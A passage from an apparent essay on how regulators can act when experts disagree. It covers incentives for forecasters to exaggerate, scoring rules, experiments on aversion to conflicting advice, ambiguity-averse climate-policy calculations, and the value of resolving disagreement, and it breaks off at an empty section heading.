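Extreme forecasts come from contests in which the winners take all the attention. Imagine 100 economists who agree that the chance of a recession is 10%, and suppose those who forecast correctly share the publicity equally. If everyone predicts no recession, an economist who switches has a 10% chance of getting all the publicity, while one who stays expects a share of just under 1%. Switching no longer helps once ten predict a recession and ninety don't, because everyone then expects a 1% share. Laster, Bennett and Geoum derive this kind of pattern in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999), where forecasters with identical beliefs publish a range of forecasts that mimics the true probability distribution.

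Laster and colleagues tested the model on twenty years of American growth forecasts. The consensus beat virtually every individual forecaster, yet they found that many forecasters departed from it substantially and regularly, by amounts that varied across industries as the model predicts. Publicity may not fully explain this behaviour. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* reports that individual forecasters revise their forecasts too much, including those who don't call themselves professionals.

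A regulator who builds a credal set from public statements could therefore mistake exaggeration by competing experts for real disagreement. The contest model fits forecasts for 2100 less well, because nobody will declare a winner for decades, but a striking number can still attract attention as soon as someone publishes it.

### Paying for accuracy

A *proper scoring rule* penalises inaccurate forecasts in such a way that experts minimise their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. The rule is *strictly* proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty, a condition that *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination* (2021) sets out formally. A common example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For someone who believes 25%, the expected penalty from reporting q is

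0.25(1 − q)² + 0.75q² = 0.1875 + (q − 0.25)².

The concerned group can secure restriction under minimax regret by reporting 37.3% instead of the 25% it believes, which adds only 0.015 to its expected Brier score penalty. By its own estimate, this would save society 40. If the group gives its own penalty and society's saving equal weight, the penalty would have to be about 2,650 per unit of Brier score to deter it from exaggerating.

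The incentive is even weaker for questions about the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a penalty due in 2100 counts for about 11% of its face value today, and most of the experts won't be alive to pay it. If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody can collect the penalty. The expected penalty is then only 0.75q², which is lowest at q = 0, so experts do best by reporting no risk.

Scoring is also a problem when the forecasts describe what would happen without intervention, as they do in the regulator's table. If a group exaggerates and the regulator restricts the technology, nobody finds out whether it would have caused a disaster, so the group's forecast is never scored. The group risks a penalty for exaggerating only if the regulator doesn't restrict the technology.

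Imprecise forecasts are even harder to score. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, adapted the Brier score to experts who give a lower and an upper probability. They proved that no strictly proper score for such forecasts can be a single real number. They also have a positive result for forecasters who choose by maximin, either alone or after applying E-admissibility. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, use a slightly more general version of the impossibility theorem to argue that imprecise beliefs are incompatible with judging beliefs purely by their accuracy.

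*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) traces the impossibility partly to leaving out the decision maker who will use the forecast. An expert with a range of probabilities has a range of expected scores for each report, and often can't tell which report is best. The decision maker can settle which is best by choosing how to resolve the ambiguity. In the regulator's case, that would mean telling experts something about the decision rule, which is what made exaggeration possible.

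### What the remedies lose when the extreme expert is right

In this example, four experts say 0.1% and a fifth says 25%. The last two columns show how much more the chosen option is expected to lose than the best one, the first if the fifth expert is right and the second if the other four are.

| Rule | Choice | Fifth expert secures restriction by reporting | Extra loss if the fifth is right | Extra loss if the four are right |
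|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Maximin | Restrict strictly | above 16.7% | 0 | 99 |
| Minimax regret | Require safeguards | above 37.3% | 40 | 19.48 |
| Mean | Require safeguards | above 82.9% | 40 | 19.48 |
| Median or trimmed mean | Leave alone | no report is enough | 150 | 0 |

The median and the trimmed mean protect the regulator from one dishonest expert, but they do so by ignoring an honest expert too. Trimming also fails if a second expert joins the dishonest one, as in the earlier panel. An honest expert who knows there is a penalty for standing out may also change their report. Franaszek and Lewandowski, in *Consensus Seeking*, study a voting rule that excludes the juror furthest from the average, and find that it gives jurors a reason to align with the average. This probably reduces manipulation when jurors mostly agree, but it also gives a juror with unusual information a reason to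 hide it.

Sometimes the right answer is more extreme than any expert's report. Piccione and Rubinstein point out in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* that two weak signs of a rare event can together be strong evidence for it. If a danger has a prior probability of 1%, and two experts each have independent evidence that is ten times as likely if the danger is real, both will report about 9%. Someone who combined the evidence would get about 50%. A regulator who used the mean or median of the reports would also get about 9%, and would require safeguards when it should restrict. Asking experts for their evidence as well as their number would reduce this error and make a dishonest number harder to defend.

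To avoid the long wait for distant forecasts to resolve, a regulator could weight experts by their scores on questions about the next year or two. But the strongest believers in AI risk in Karger and colleagues' tournament stood out only in their long-range forecasts, so short-term scores might barely distinguish them from the sceptics and would give no credit to an expert who was right only about 2100.

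In Krishna and Morgan's model, whether a second opinion is worth having depends on whether the advisers are biased in the same direction. Disclosure of interests helps the regulator work this out, which matters in disputes over AI because some of those supplying evidence have a stake in the result. But wanting restriction isn't itself a sign of bias, because anyone who honestly believed the 25% estimate and accepted the regulator's loss figures would want it. A regulator that heavily discounted the group's view for favoring restriction could leave the technology alone, at an extra expected loss of 150 if the group was right.

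## Experiments on how people act on conflicting experts

Even when experts report honestly, officials may not follow any formal rule for handling their disagreement. Psychologists and economists test this by giving people advice from two experts and observing what they choose or how much they would pay. Many of the experiments compare cases where the two experts give different precise estimates with cases where both give the same vague estimate.

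*Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) reports three studies in which people generally preferred experts who were vague but agreed over equally believable experts who contradicted each other. They also considered the conflicting experts less credible. But when the outcome at stake was bad, the subjects split almost evenly between the two kinds of advice. This exception matters to a regulator trying to limit losses.

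### Premiums quoted by insurers

*Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance* (Cabantous, 2007) surveyed 78 French actuaries, who price possible losses professionally. They charged more when the probability of a loss was uncertain, and more when estimates of that probability conflicted than when they were imprecise.

A later study with 80 American insurers, about two-thirds of them actuaries, did not clearly confirm the second result. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked them to imagine insuring 1,000 homes against a disaster that would cost $100,000 per damaged home. Two modelling firms estimated the annual probability of damage. Each insurer priced three of nine scenarios. The table shows the geometric mean of the one-year premiums, in dollars.

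| Hazard | Both firms say 1% | Both say 0.5% to 2% | One says 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fire | 1,137 | 1,614 | 1,479 |
| Flood | 1,342 | 1,620 | 1,758 |
| Hurricane | 1,369 | 1,549 | 1,765 |
| All three | 1,281 | 1,596 | 1,668 |

Overall, premiums were 4.5% higher under conflict than under imprecision, but the difference was not statistically significant. Fire was the only individual hazard with a significant difference, and insurers charged less for it under conflict.

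Premiums were 25% to 30% higher in the two uncertain cases than when the firms agreed on 1%, but much of this increase may not be due to dislike of ambiguity. The researchers chose 1% because it is the geometric mean of 0.5% and 2%. An insurer who took the arithmetic mean would get 1.25% and expect to lose $1,250 per home instead of $1,000, which alone would raise the premium by 25%.

Cabantous and colleagues tried to correct for this by subtracting the expected loss from each premium, but they subtracted $1,125 instead of $1,250. With the right figure, the average margin is about $857 under imprecision and $823 under conflict, compared with $632 under agreement. The insurers still seem averse to ambiguity, though less than the published margins suggest.

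An insurer might also charge more because it needs extra capital to survive a bad year. *Ambiguity and insurance* derives higher premiums from a survival constraint that depends on the range of estimates. This explanation fits the American study less well, because the insurers were told to leave the cost of capital out of their prices.

The study also casts doubt on the idea that people dislike conflict because it makes experts look incompetent. For fire, every insurer thought both firms were competent when the firms agreed, compared with 79% when the firms were vague and 60% when they conflicted. Yet these insurers charged less for conflict than for vagueness. For hurricanes, conflict barely affected the firms' reputation, and about half the insurers thought it was unusual for two firms to agree on exactly 1%. People may expect experts to agree only where there are plenty of data, as there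 are for house fires. If so, disagreement about AI catastrophe should damage experts' credibility less than disagreement about fires.

### Experts who sound certain

Conflict can even make a danger seem smaller. Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012), in *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs*, asked 61 engineering students in Paris to choose repeatedly between a sure loss and a possible loss of €1,000. The losses were imaginary, and each student received a flat €10. When the average estimate of the risk was 10%, the students considered the following sure losses as bad as the gamble:

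| Advice | Equivalent sure loss |
|---|---:|
| One expert says 0%, the other 20% | €102 |
| Both say 10% | €146 |
| Both say 0% to 20% | €221 |

The researchers propose that people give extra weight to an expert who is certain. When the estimates average 10%, the certain expert rules out the loss, so the danger seems smaller. When they average 90%, the certain expert says the loss will definitely happen. This fits the finding that conflict and vagueness had significantly different effects only at these two averages.

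A second experiment, with 63 students in Rotterdam, provided only weak support. Baillon and colleagues also asked these students for their own best estimate of the probability. When the experts conflicted, the students' estimates differed significantly from the experts' average only when that average was 90%, and then by one percentage point. At 10%, the students' estimates matched the average, but the students still treated vague advice as worse than conflicting advice. Some of the gap at 10% is therefore probably due to a dislike of vagueness rather than trust in the expert who was certain.

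If officials do favour certainty, experts have another reason to exaggerate. The sceptics could gain by reporting zero instead of 0.1% if an official found a report of zero especially convincing.

### Separate and side-by-side judgements

Some of the contradictory results may come from how researchers ask the question. In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, participants showed indistinguishable attitudes to conflict and vagueness when they chose between a small certain payment and a larger uncertain one. But when they chose directly between a lottery with conflicting information and an otherwise identical one with vague information, they overwhelmingly avoided the conflict. A poster by Dan, Sanghvi and Levy (2023), *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions*, describes a similar design, in which participants choose between a sure $5 and lotteries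 worth up to $120.

This could explain why conflict aversion was clear in Smithson's comparisons but not in the American insurers' prices. It doesn't explain why the French actuaries, who also set prices, charged more for conflict.

A regulator usually has one panel and several options, so separate judgements are the better guide to its behaviour. A government choosing which of two reports to rely on is more likely to compare them directly. A commission that merged its members' forecasts into one range might then look better than one that published the disagreement, even if both had the same evidence.

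### Policymakers at the Paris climate conference

Berger and Bosetti, in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, tested 80 people from 49 countries at the United Nations climate conference in Paris in December 2015. They use "policymakers" broadly. Forty-three participants were negotiators, and most of the others came from campaign groups or universities. Participants could win €50 by betting on the colour of a ball, but only one in 50 would play for real money. In a second experiment, 189 students in Milan could win €15, and each played one randomly chosen bet for real.

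Each participant compared an urn of 50 red and 50 black balls with each of three alternatives, choosing both the urn and the colour to bet on.

| Alternative urn | Group | Preferred the 50–50 urn | Indifferent | Preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A coin toss makes it all red or all black | Policymakers | 24 | 41 | 15 |
| | Students | 33 | 134 | 22 |
| One expert says all red, the other all black | Policymakers | 41 | 23 | 16 |
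| | Students | 118 | 59 | 12 |
| 100 balls, colours unknown | Policymakers | 46 | 22 | 12 |
| | Students | 133 | 39 | 17 |

About half the policymakers preferred the 50–50 urn to the one on which the experts disagreed. Distrust of one expert can't explain this, because anyone who trusted the first expert slightly more could bet on red from the disputed urn and expect to win more than half the time. As in Ellsberg's thought experiment, no single probability of drawing red can explain a strict preference for the 50–50 urn.

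In *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues studied how policymakers at the same conference revised their beliefs about warming by 2100. After seeing a statistical summary of climate models' forecasts, the policymakers gave more weight to their own prior beliefs than to the forecasts. They moved further towards the forecasts when the summary also showed each model's estimate. An adviser who hides disagreement to make the science more persuasive may therefore make it less persuasive.

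### What people pay to avoid disagreement

Choices between urns show which urn people prefer, but not how strongly. In *Three Layers of Uncertainty*, Aydogan, Berger and colleagues measured the strength of such preferences by offering 125 students in Milan bets worth €20 on the colour of a card. In one version, the students knew that the deck was equally likely to hold 25% or 75% black cards. In a second, they knew the two possible compositions but not how likely each one was. In a third, they also knew that the deck might have some other composition. The researchers ran the same comparisons with decks that were 0% or 100% black.

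The second version resembles a dispute between two experts, one of whom is right. On average, the students would give up 8.4% of their expected payoff to avoid not knowing how likely each composition was. The third version adds the possibility that neither expert is right, and the students would give up a further 5.3% to avoid that. Follow-up experiments with risk professionals and with people online supported the distinction between the three kinds of uncertainty.

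These amounts are much smaller than maximin implies. Under maximin, ignoring attitudes to ordinary risk, the 25%-or-75% bet is worth half its average expected payoff and the 0%-or-100% bet is worth nothing. Giving up 8.4% is equivalent to putting 54% to 58% of the weight on the less favourable composition, depending on the deck. The regulator switches to strict restriction only at 67%, so one who started from equal weights and was as averse as these students would still require safeguards. People might be more cautious about a catastrophe than about €20, but the experiment provides no evidence on this.

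Bommier and colleagues argue that a decision maker should allow for all the experts being wrong. The extra 5.3% suggests that people care about this possibility, but the experiment doesn't test whether they would overrule a unanimous panel because of it.

### Whether ambiguity aversion is a mistake

None of these results shows that officials ought to avoid ambiguity, and in the urn experiments, paying to avoid it looks like an error. A subject who tosses a fair coin to decide whether to bet on red or black in the experts' urn will win half the time whatever the urn contains, just as with the 50–50 urn, so the experts' urn can't be the worse choice.

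A defender of ambiguity aversion can reply that the coin flip removes the ambiguity only until the coin lands. If it lands on red, the subject holds a bet on red with an unknown chance of winning, and may dislike it as much as before. The argument also works only if two bets offset each other exactly. The regulator's table has no such pair, so a preference that is a mistake with urns could still be reasonable for the regulator.

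People may also avoid ambiguity because they can't combine probabilities. The coin-toss urn tests this, since its chance of red is exactly 50%. Berger and Bosetti review earlier experiments in which people who mishandled such problems also tended to avoid ambiguity. Their own results suggest that poor arithmetic is only part of the explanation. Among those who correctly treated the coin-toss urn as equivalent to the 50–50 urn, 22 of 41 policymakers and 93 of 134 students still avoided the urn with unknown colours. Policymakers' quantitative skill affected how they handled the coin toss but not their attitude to ambiguity.

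The economist Itzhak Gilboa and his co-authors argue that ambiguity-averse people may understand probability but recognise that expected-value theory requires more information than they have. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that such people will turn down free information, which doesn't depend on them making arithmetic mistakes either. The two sides disagree about what a rational person should do, so counting how many people avoid an ambiguous urn can't settle the dispute.

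A better test of whether people are making an error would be to explain the coin argument to them and let them change their choices. Berger and Bosetti didn't do this. People who changed their choices would have been wrong by their own standards. Those who didn't would meet Gilboa and colleagues' definition of subjective rationality, because others had failed to convince them that they were wrong. Even then, a minister who dislikes unknown odds would need a further reason to make the public pay to avoid them.

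### Where the formal models fail to fit

Baillon and colleagues' results contradict the assumption, in maximin and the smooth ambiguity model, that ambiguity makes people more cautious at every level of probability. When both experts said the chance of a loss was between 80% and 100%, the Paris students treated it like a known chance of 86%. Any rule that gives more weight to the worse end of the range would put it above 90%. When the range was 0% to 20%, they treated it like a known chance of 19%, which is close to the worst case. A regulator with the same attitudes would be very cautious about improbable disasters and slightly optimistic about probable ones.

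Gajdos and Vergnaud's model does better in one respect, because it allows people to react differently to conflict and vagueness. But it doesn't allow conflict to make people less cautious. When one expert said 0% and the other 20%, the Paris students treated the danger like a known chance of 6%. To fit that figure, the model's measure of aversion to conflict would have to be −0.4, but its minimum is 0. The Rotterdam students, who stayed close to 10%, fit the model with a value of about 0.

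Smithson's subjects trusted disagreeing experts less, as did the American insurers when judging the firms that estimated fire risk. The model's Dominance condition rules this out. Dominance may still be good advice for a regulator who has checked the experts' competence separately, but it doesn't describe how people respond to a disagreement they have just heard about.

Experiments can also inform the choice of curve in the smooth ambiguity model. In *Ellsberg Re-revisited*, Berger and Bosetti (2016) found that people's ambiguity aversion weakens when their payoffs rise by a fixed amount and stays constant when payoffs rise in proportion. The exponential curve, under which a fixed cost never changes a choice, rules out the first effect. An official who uses it will therefore sometimes choose differently from the public, though the experiment involved small gains rather than large losses.

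Differences between individuals, like those among the policymakers at the Paris conference, are a problem for any single rule. If a regulator lets each official judge how to handle expert disagreement, the decision could depend on which official is in charge.

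## Climate policy calculated under rival scientific models

Climate economists have applied several of these rules to real scientific disagreements and compared the results with those of expected value. They usually rely on an *integrated assessment model*, which joins a model of economic growth to a simple model of the climate. William Nordhaus developed the best-known one, DICE. In DICE, emissions warm the planet, and a *damage function* determines how much that warming reduces economic output. *Abatement*, or cutting emissions, reduces output now but prevents damage later.

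### Twenty estimates of climate sensitivity

*Climate sensitivity* is the eventual rise in average global temperature if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. Published probability distributions for it differ because research groups use different climate models, data and statistical methods. In *Ambiguity and Climate Policy* (2010), Millner, Dietz and Heal applied the smooth ambiguity model to 20 of these distributions, weighted equally.

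Heal and Millner (2017), in *Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Environmental Economics*, advise against naively merging the 20 distributions into one, although that would be simpler. The climate models share data and physical equations, so their results aren't independent. Weighting the models soundly would also require a measure of how well each one predicts. Analysts who combine election polls can measure this from past elections, but nobody has a comparable record for the economic effects of large changes in the climate.

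The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose an emissions path. The options were business as usual, a path meant to limit carbon dioxide to 560 parts per million (twice the pre-industrial level) and a stricter path meant to limit it to 420.
2. Run DICE with climate sensitivities from 1°C to 10°C to see how much people would consume in each period.
3. Calculate the path's expected welfare under each of the 20 distributions.
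4. Combine the 20 results, giving extra weight to the worse ones.
5. Express the gain over business as usual as a percentage of consumption.

The parameter ξ sets the strength of the extra weighting and is 0 for expected-value reasoning. Millner and colleagues use ξ = 10 to represent someone averse to ambiguity. This is the upper end of a range that other economists derived by assuming, based on experiments, that people would give up 10% of a bet's expected value to avoid unknown probabilities.

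With DICE's standard damage function, ambiguity aversion makes little difference. Raising ξ from 0 to 50 increases the gain from the 560 path from 0.63% to 0.76%, and the gain from the 420 path from about 0.09% to 0.25%. The 560 path remains the better of the two even under extreme aversion. These figures assume that the disagreement about climate sensitivity never ends, but the results are almost the same if it ends after 30 years.

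### Why the damage function matters

Under the standard damage function, 5°C of warming reduces output by only 6.5%. Five degrees is more than the difference in temperature between today and the coldest part of the last ice age, so nobody has data on how it would affect a modern economy. Millner and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with a steeper function from the economist Martin Weitzman. Both functions give a loss of 1.7% at 2.5°C of warming, but Weitzman's rises to 9% at 4°C and 25% at 5°C.

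With the steeper function, the 560 path gains more than 20% of consumption at every level of risk aversion they plotted. Ambiguity aversion now also adds a large premium, especially when risk aversion is high. Millner and colleagues explain the change with a formula from earlier theoretical work for the rate at which to discount future benefits:

discount rate = δ + ημ − ½η²(σ² + σ₀²) − ½ξ|1 − η²|σ₀²

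Here δ is impatience, η is risk aversion and μ is the expected growth rate of consumption. σ is the spread of growth within each distribution, and σ₀ is the spread between the distributions' average growth rates. Ambiguity aversion appears only in the last term, where it multiplies σ₀².

Suppose η is 2 and ξ is 10, so that the last term is 15σ₀². If the distributions' average growth rates typically differ by 0.1 percentage points, aversion lowers the discount rate by a negligible 0.0015 points. If they differ by 1 point, it lowers the rate by 0.15 points, which would make preventing a loss 150 years from now worth about 25% more today.

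Under the standard damage function, σ₀ is tiny because even the most alarming distributions imply modest losses relative to economic growth. Under the steeper function, the spread between distributions, relative to average growth, is 10 to 100 times as large in the twenty-second century. The formula's assumptions don't exactly match the DICE runs, but it correctly predicts their odd result that ambiguity aversion has no effect under either damage function when η is exactly 1, because the formula's last term is then zero.

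### Aversion and the pattern of disagreement

In a study published in 2007, Zickfeld and colleagues interviewed twelve climate scientists about a possible collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries heat north. Eleven of them estimated the probability of a collapse at different levels of warming by 2100. Three gave zero at every level. Four gave 5% or more at 2°C, three gave 40% or more at 4°C, and two gave 90% at 6°C.

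Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni, in *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion*, used these estimates to distinguish two reasons why ambiguity might lead to more abatement. The first is that some people prefer to do more for the future simply because it has become more ambiguous. The second is that abatement may reduce the experts' disagreement, measured as the variance of their probabilities at a given level of abatement. Abatement lowers this variance if the most worried experts also tend to expect abatement to reduce the probability most.

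The Atlantic estimates show this pattern, since the experts differ much less about a slightly warmer world than about a very hot one. The regulator's options show it too, since the two groups' expected losses differ by 249 if the regulator leaves the technology alone, by about 120 with safeguards, and not at all with strict restriction.

To isolate the effect of preferences, Berger and colleagues invented a panel whose members disagreed by the same amount at every temperature. They chose its estimates so that an expected-utility maximiser would abate as much as with the real panel. Ambiguity aversion then had almost no effect on the incentive to abate, except when it was extreme. Preferences still matter, because someone indifferent to ambiguity wouldn't pay to reduce disagreement. But the result suggests that an adviser should find out how the experts' estimates change with the policy, as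 well as how far apart they are today.

They then added the collapse to DICE, assuming it would permanently destroy another 20% of output after 2100. The table shows some of their results. Abatement is the reduction in total emissions from 2010 to 2100, compared with a version of DICE without the collapse.

| Assumptions | Extra abatement | Carbon price in 2015, per tonne of CO₂ | Warming by 2100 |
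|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No collapse possible | 0 | $17.70 | 3.1°C |
| Aversion to risk and to disagreement both 1 (expected utility) | 15.3% | $20.80 | 2.89°C |
| Aversion to risk 1, to disagreement 10 | 18.8% | $21.50 | 2.84°C |
| Aversion to risk 10, to disagreement 1 | 32.2% | $24.40 | 2.65°C |

Most of the extra abatement in the third row comes from including the collapse in the calculation, which expected-value reasoning also requires. Raising aversion to disagreement from 1 to 10 adds 3.5 percentage points, while raising aversion to ordinary risk by the same amount adds about 17.

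The effect also depends heavily on the assumed loss of output from a collapse, which Berger and colleagues call speculative. With risk aversion at 4, raising aversion to disagreement from 0 to 10 reduces emissions by 1.3% if the loss is 10% of output, 8.1% if it is 20%, and 19.8% if it is 30%.

### Carbon prices and emissions paths

The widest disagreement in these calculations is over whether human emissions cause serious warming. Van der Ploeg and Rezai (2018), in *The Agnostic's Response to Climate Deniers*, used DICE to calculate how the carbon price for 2020 should change if policymakers gave those who deny it a 10% chance of being right. The price falls from $21 to $19 per tonne of carbon dioxide with the relatively high discount rate that Nordhaus favours, and from $91 to $84 with the lower rate that the economist Nicholas Stern favours.

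The carbon price changes little because the deniers' recommendation of no price gets only a tenth of the weight. Choosing Stern's discount rate instead of Nordhaus's raises the price more than fourfold. Much of that choice is a judgement about how much future people's welfare should count, so the price depends far more on this dispute about values than on the one about facts.

In a simpler version of the problem, policymakers either price carbon or do nothing. According to a summary on VoxEU, pricing carbon gives higher expected welfare if the probability that the deniers are right is less than 70%. Under maximin, pricing carbon is always the better choice, because an unnecessary carbon price does much less harm than unchecked warming, which would peak at 7°C. Minimax regret leads to the same choice.

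At the 70% threshold, 0.7 times the loss from an unnecessary carbon price equals 0.3 times the loss from failing to adopt a necessary one, so the first loss is about 43% as large as the second. With two options and two views, minimax regret selects whichever option would be better if both views were equally likely. Here it selects the carbon price, because 50% is well below the threshold. Both cautious rules therefore agree with expected welfare for anyone who gives the deniers less than a 70% chance of being right, but not for someone who is 99% sure that they are right.

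Rezai and van der Ploeg (2017) also tried degrees of ambiguity aversion between expected utility and maximin, and carbon pricing remained the robust response across a wide range of tests.

Other economists have applied minimax regret to disagreements among climate models. Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021) proposed it in *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis* as a way to choose a policy without weighting the models' forecasts, and illustrated it with six prominent climate models. The review *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes similar work by Iverson on disputes about climate sensitivity, the damage function and the weight on environmental goals.

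*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) reports a larger calculation, using 100 model structures built from the published literature. The researchers found the best policy for each structure, averaging over its uncertain parameters but assigning no probabilities to the structures themselves. They then tested all 100 policies under every structure and chose the one with the smallest maximum regret, which led to faster emissions cuts.

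This method considers only policies that are optimal under at least one model, so in the regulator's problem it would leave out safeguards and choose strict restriction. With 100 structures, some candidate is probably close to any good compromise, but adding a few policies that are not optimal under any model would test this.

### When caution means doing less

Caution can favour more abatement when experts disagree about the danger of climate change, and less when they disagree about the cost of abatement. KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025) summarises a study by Peixin Liu, Hao Wang and Lihong Zhang, who applied the smooth ambiguity model to each source of ambiguity separately. Without ambiguity, their best policy cuts emissions by 51.49%. Aversion to ambiguity about climate sensitivity raises the cut to 56.93%, aversion to ambiguity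 about economic damage raises it to 54.11%, and aversion to ambiguity about the cost of abatement lowers it to 48.79%.

The regulator could face the same reversal. Suppose both groups put the probability of catastrophe at 17%, but one expects strict restriction to cost 40 and the other expects it to cost 150. With equal weights, the expected loss is 95 for restriction and 101.6 for safeguards, so a regulator minimising expected loss restricts the technology. Under the smooth ambiguity model at g = 2, restriction scores about 110 and the regulator switches to safeguards. The regulator also chooses safeguards under maximin, but still chooses restriction under minimax regret, because its largest regret is 48.4, compared with 61.6 for safeguards.

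Millner and colleagues describe the general principle that greater ambiguity aversion favours whichever policy narrows the spread of expected results. In one of their simplified examples, this means more abatement if its expected benefit exceeds its cost, and less if it doesn't.

Athanassoglou and Bosetti (2014), in *Setting environmental policy when experts disagree*, studied European Union spending on renewable energy research using 14 experts' forecasts of the cost of solar electricity in 2030. Each expert gave forecasts for three levels of spending. An energy and climate model converted the forecasts into economic benefits, which were zero if solar power cost more than 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

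Athanassoglou and Bosetti start by weighting the experts equally, then let the weights vary within a limit. At one setting, no expert can receive more than about 31% of the weight. They find the best and worst average results under the permitted weights and combine them with the Hurwicz rule. The table shows the net benefit of each spending level in billions of dollars, first with equal weights and then with all the weight on the least or most favourable expert.

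| Research spending | Equal weights | Least favourable expert | Most favourable expert |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Current level | 1.36 | **−3.67** | 22.7 |
| 50% more | 7.8 | −5.5 | 33.3 |
| Double | **20** | −7.35 | **70.9** |

The most pessimistic expert expects no benefit at any spending level, so the worst result is the cost of the programme. The cheapest programme is therefore best under maximin, and by the same logic spending nothing would be better still. Doubling the budget is best in most other cases. Under the Hurwicz rule, even if any single expert can be given all the weight, the current budget is best only when the rule puts more than about 93% of its weight on the worst case.

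With all 14 experts on the panel, the 50% increase is never the best choice, so the middle option doesn't always work as a compromise. But the results depend on who is on the panel. With only three of them, the 50% increase is best in most cases and doubling is never best.

The next table compares these findings with what expected value recommends.

| Expert disagreement | Rule | Expected-value benchmark | Result under the rule |
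|---|---|---|---|
| Climate sensitivity, 20 distributions, standard damages | Smooth ambiguity model, ξ = 50 | 560 path gains 0.63% | It gains 0.76% |
| Atlantic circulation, 11 experts | Smooth ambiguity model, aversion to disagreement 10 | 15.3% extra abatement | 18.8% |
| Whether emissions cause serious warming, two views | Maximin or minimax regret | Price carbon if deniers are less than 70% likely to be right | Price carbon |
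| Climate sensitivity, Liu's model | Smooth ambiguity model | Cut emissions by 51.49% | Cut by 56.93% |
| Economic damage, Liu's model | Smooth ambiguity model | Cut emissions by 51.49% | Cut by 54.11% |
| Cost of abatement, Liu's model | Smooth ambiguity model | Cut emissions by 51.49% | Cut by 48.79% |
| Solar research, 14 experts | Maximin | Double spending | Keep current spending |

The percentages aren't comparable across calculations. But the direction of the change depends on what the experts disagree about, so a government can't defend strict climate policy just by saying it is cautious about uncertainty. It would have to show that the policy makes the outcome depend less on which expert is right.

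### What the listed models leave out

Each calculation treats the listed models or experts as the only possibilities. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) argues that there is no reason to think any of the six climate models in the minimax-regret studies is correct. It proposes giving each known model a degree of membership in the list and adding a "residual state" to represent the possibility that all of them are wrong. A planner would still need some idea of how each policy would perform in the residual state before applying a decision rule that includes it.

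Millner and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation allows for no surprises. It also treats only climate sensitivity as ambiguous, though the choice of damage function changed their results much more. They ran the smooth ambiguity model separately under each of two damage functions instead of treating the functions as rival expert opinions.

In a 1997 study described by Athanassoglou and Bosetti, Woodward and Bishop considered two stylised experts, one who expected moderate climate damages and one who expected catastrophic damages. Woodward and Bishop argued for maximin, which recommends the emissions path that is best if the pessimist is right. Maximin does not settle whether the pessimist's damage function should be considered at all.

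More data may not soon settle how much economic damage warming will do. Heal and Millner point out that the planet has warmed only slightly since industrialisation, so the effect on economic growth is hard to detect. A model that reproduces the past century's growth could still be wrong about a much hotter world. They see no empirical or theoretical justification for the usual assumption that damage rises roughly with the square of temperature, yet that assumption largely determines the estimated cost of extreme warming.

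Athanassoglou and Bosetti suggest a use for their method that doesn't require anyone to accept ambiguity aversion. A government can start by weighting the experts equally, then vary the weights and see whether the recommended policy changes. If a small change in the weights reverses the decision, the government should examine the experts' credibility more carefully before acting. In their solar example, small changes usually didn't reverse the decision, so most governments could double the budget without first deciding which experts to trust.

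## Calculating whether to resolve a disagreement before acting

Whether experts can resolve a disagreement depends partly on how long a regulator can wait to decide. A regulator can sometimes delay its decision and pay for research that might show which experts are right. The *value of information* is how much the regulator can expect this research to improve its decision. The research is worth funding only if this value exceeds the price of the research plus any harm done while the regulator waits.

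### What an answer is worth

Runge, Converse and Lyons (2011), in *Which uncertainty?*, give the standard formulas in terms of gains. For losses, they amount to

value of information = min_a E[L(a)] − E_x[min_a E[L(a) | x]]

where L(a) is the loss from option a, x is what the regulator will learn, and E is an average weighted by probability. The first term is the expected loss from the best option today. The second is the average loss if the regulator learns x first and then picks the best option. If x settles every uncertainty, the result is the *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI). If x settles only some of them, it is the *partial* EVPI.

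If the regulator gives the two groups equal weight, it requires safeguards and expects to lose 80.24. If it learned that the sceptics were right, it would leave the technology alone and expect to lose 1. If it learned that the concerned group was right, it would restrict the technology and lose 100. These two losses average 50.5, so learning which group is right before acting is worth 29.74.

This is a partial EVPI, because knowing which group has the right probability doesn't reveal whether the catastrophe will happen. A regulator that knew whether it would happen would lose either 0 or 100, for an average of 12.55. Perfect information is therefore worth 67.69, and settling the experts' dispute would provide about 44% of that.

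The value of resolving the disagreement is highest when the regulator is close to switching options. It peaks at about 33 when the concerned group has 67% of the weight, the point at which restriction becomes a better option than safeguards. It falls to 7.5 when that group has 5% of the weight and to about 5 when the group has 95%.

The size of a disagreement is a poor guide to the value of resolving it. If one group said 17% and the other 90%, both would want strict restriction, so learning which was right would be worth nothing. If they said 3% and 5%, the first would leave the technology alone and the second would require safeguards. With equal weight on each group, settling that two-point difference would be worth 2.2.

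Research is seldom conclusive, so suppose a study identifies the right group 80% of the time, whichever group that is. If it favours the concerned group, the regulator restricts the technology. If it favours the sceptics, the regulator keeps the safeguards, because a 20% chance that the concerned group is right is still too high to leave the technology alone. The study is worth about 8, little more than a quarter of what a certain answer would be worth. A study that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because the regulator would require safeguards whatever the result.

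### The value under other rules

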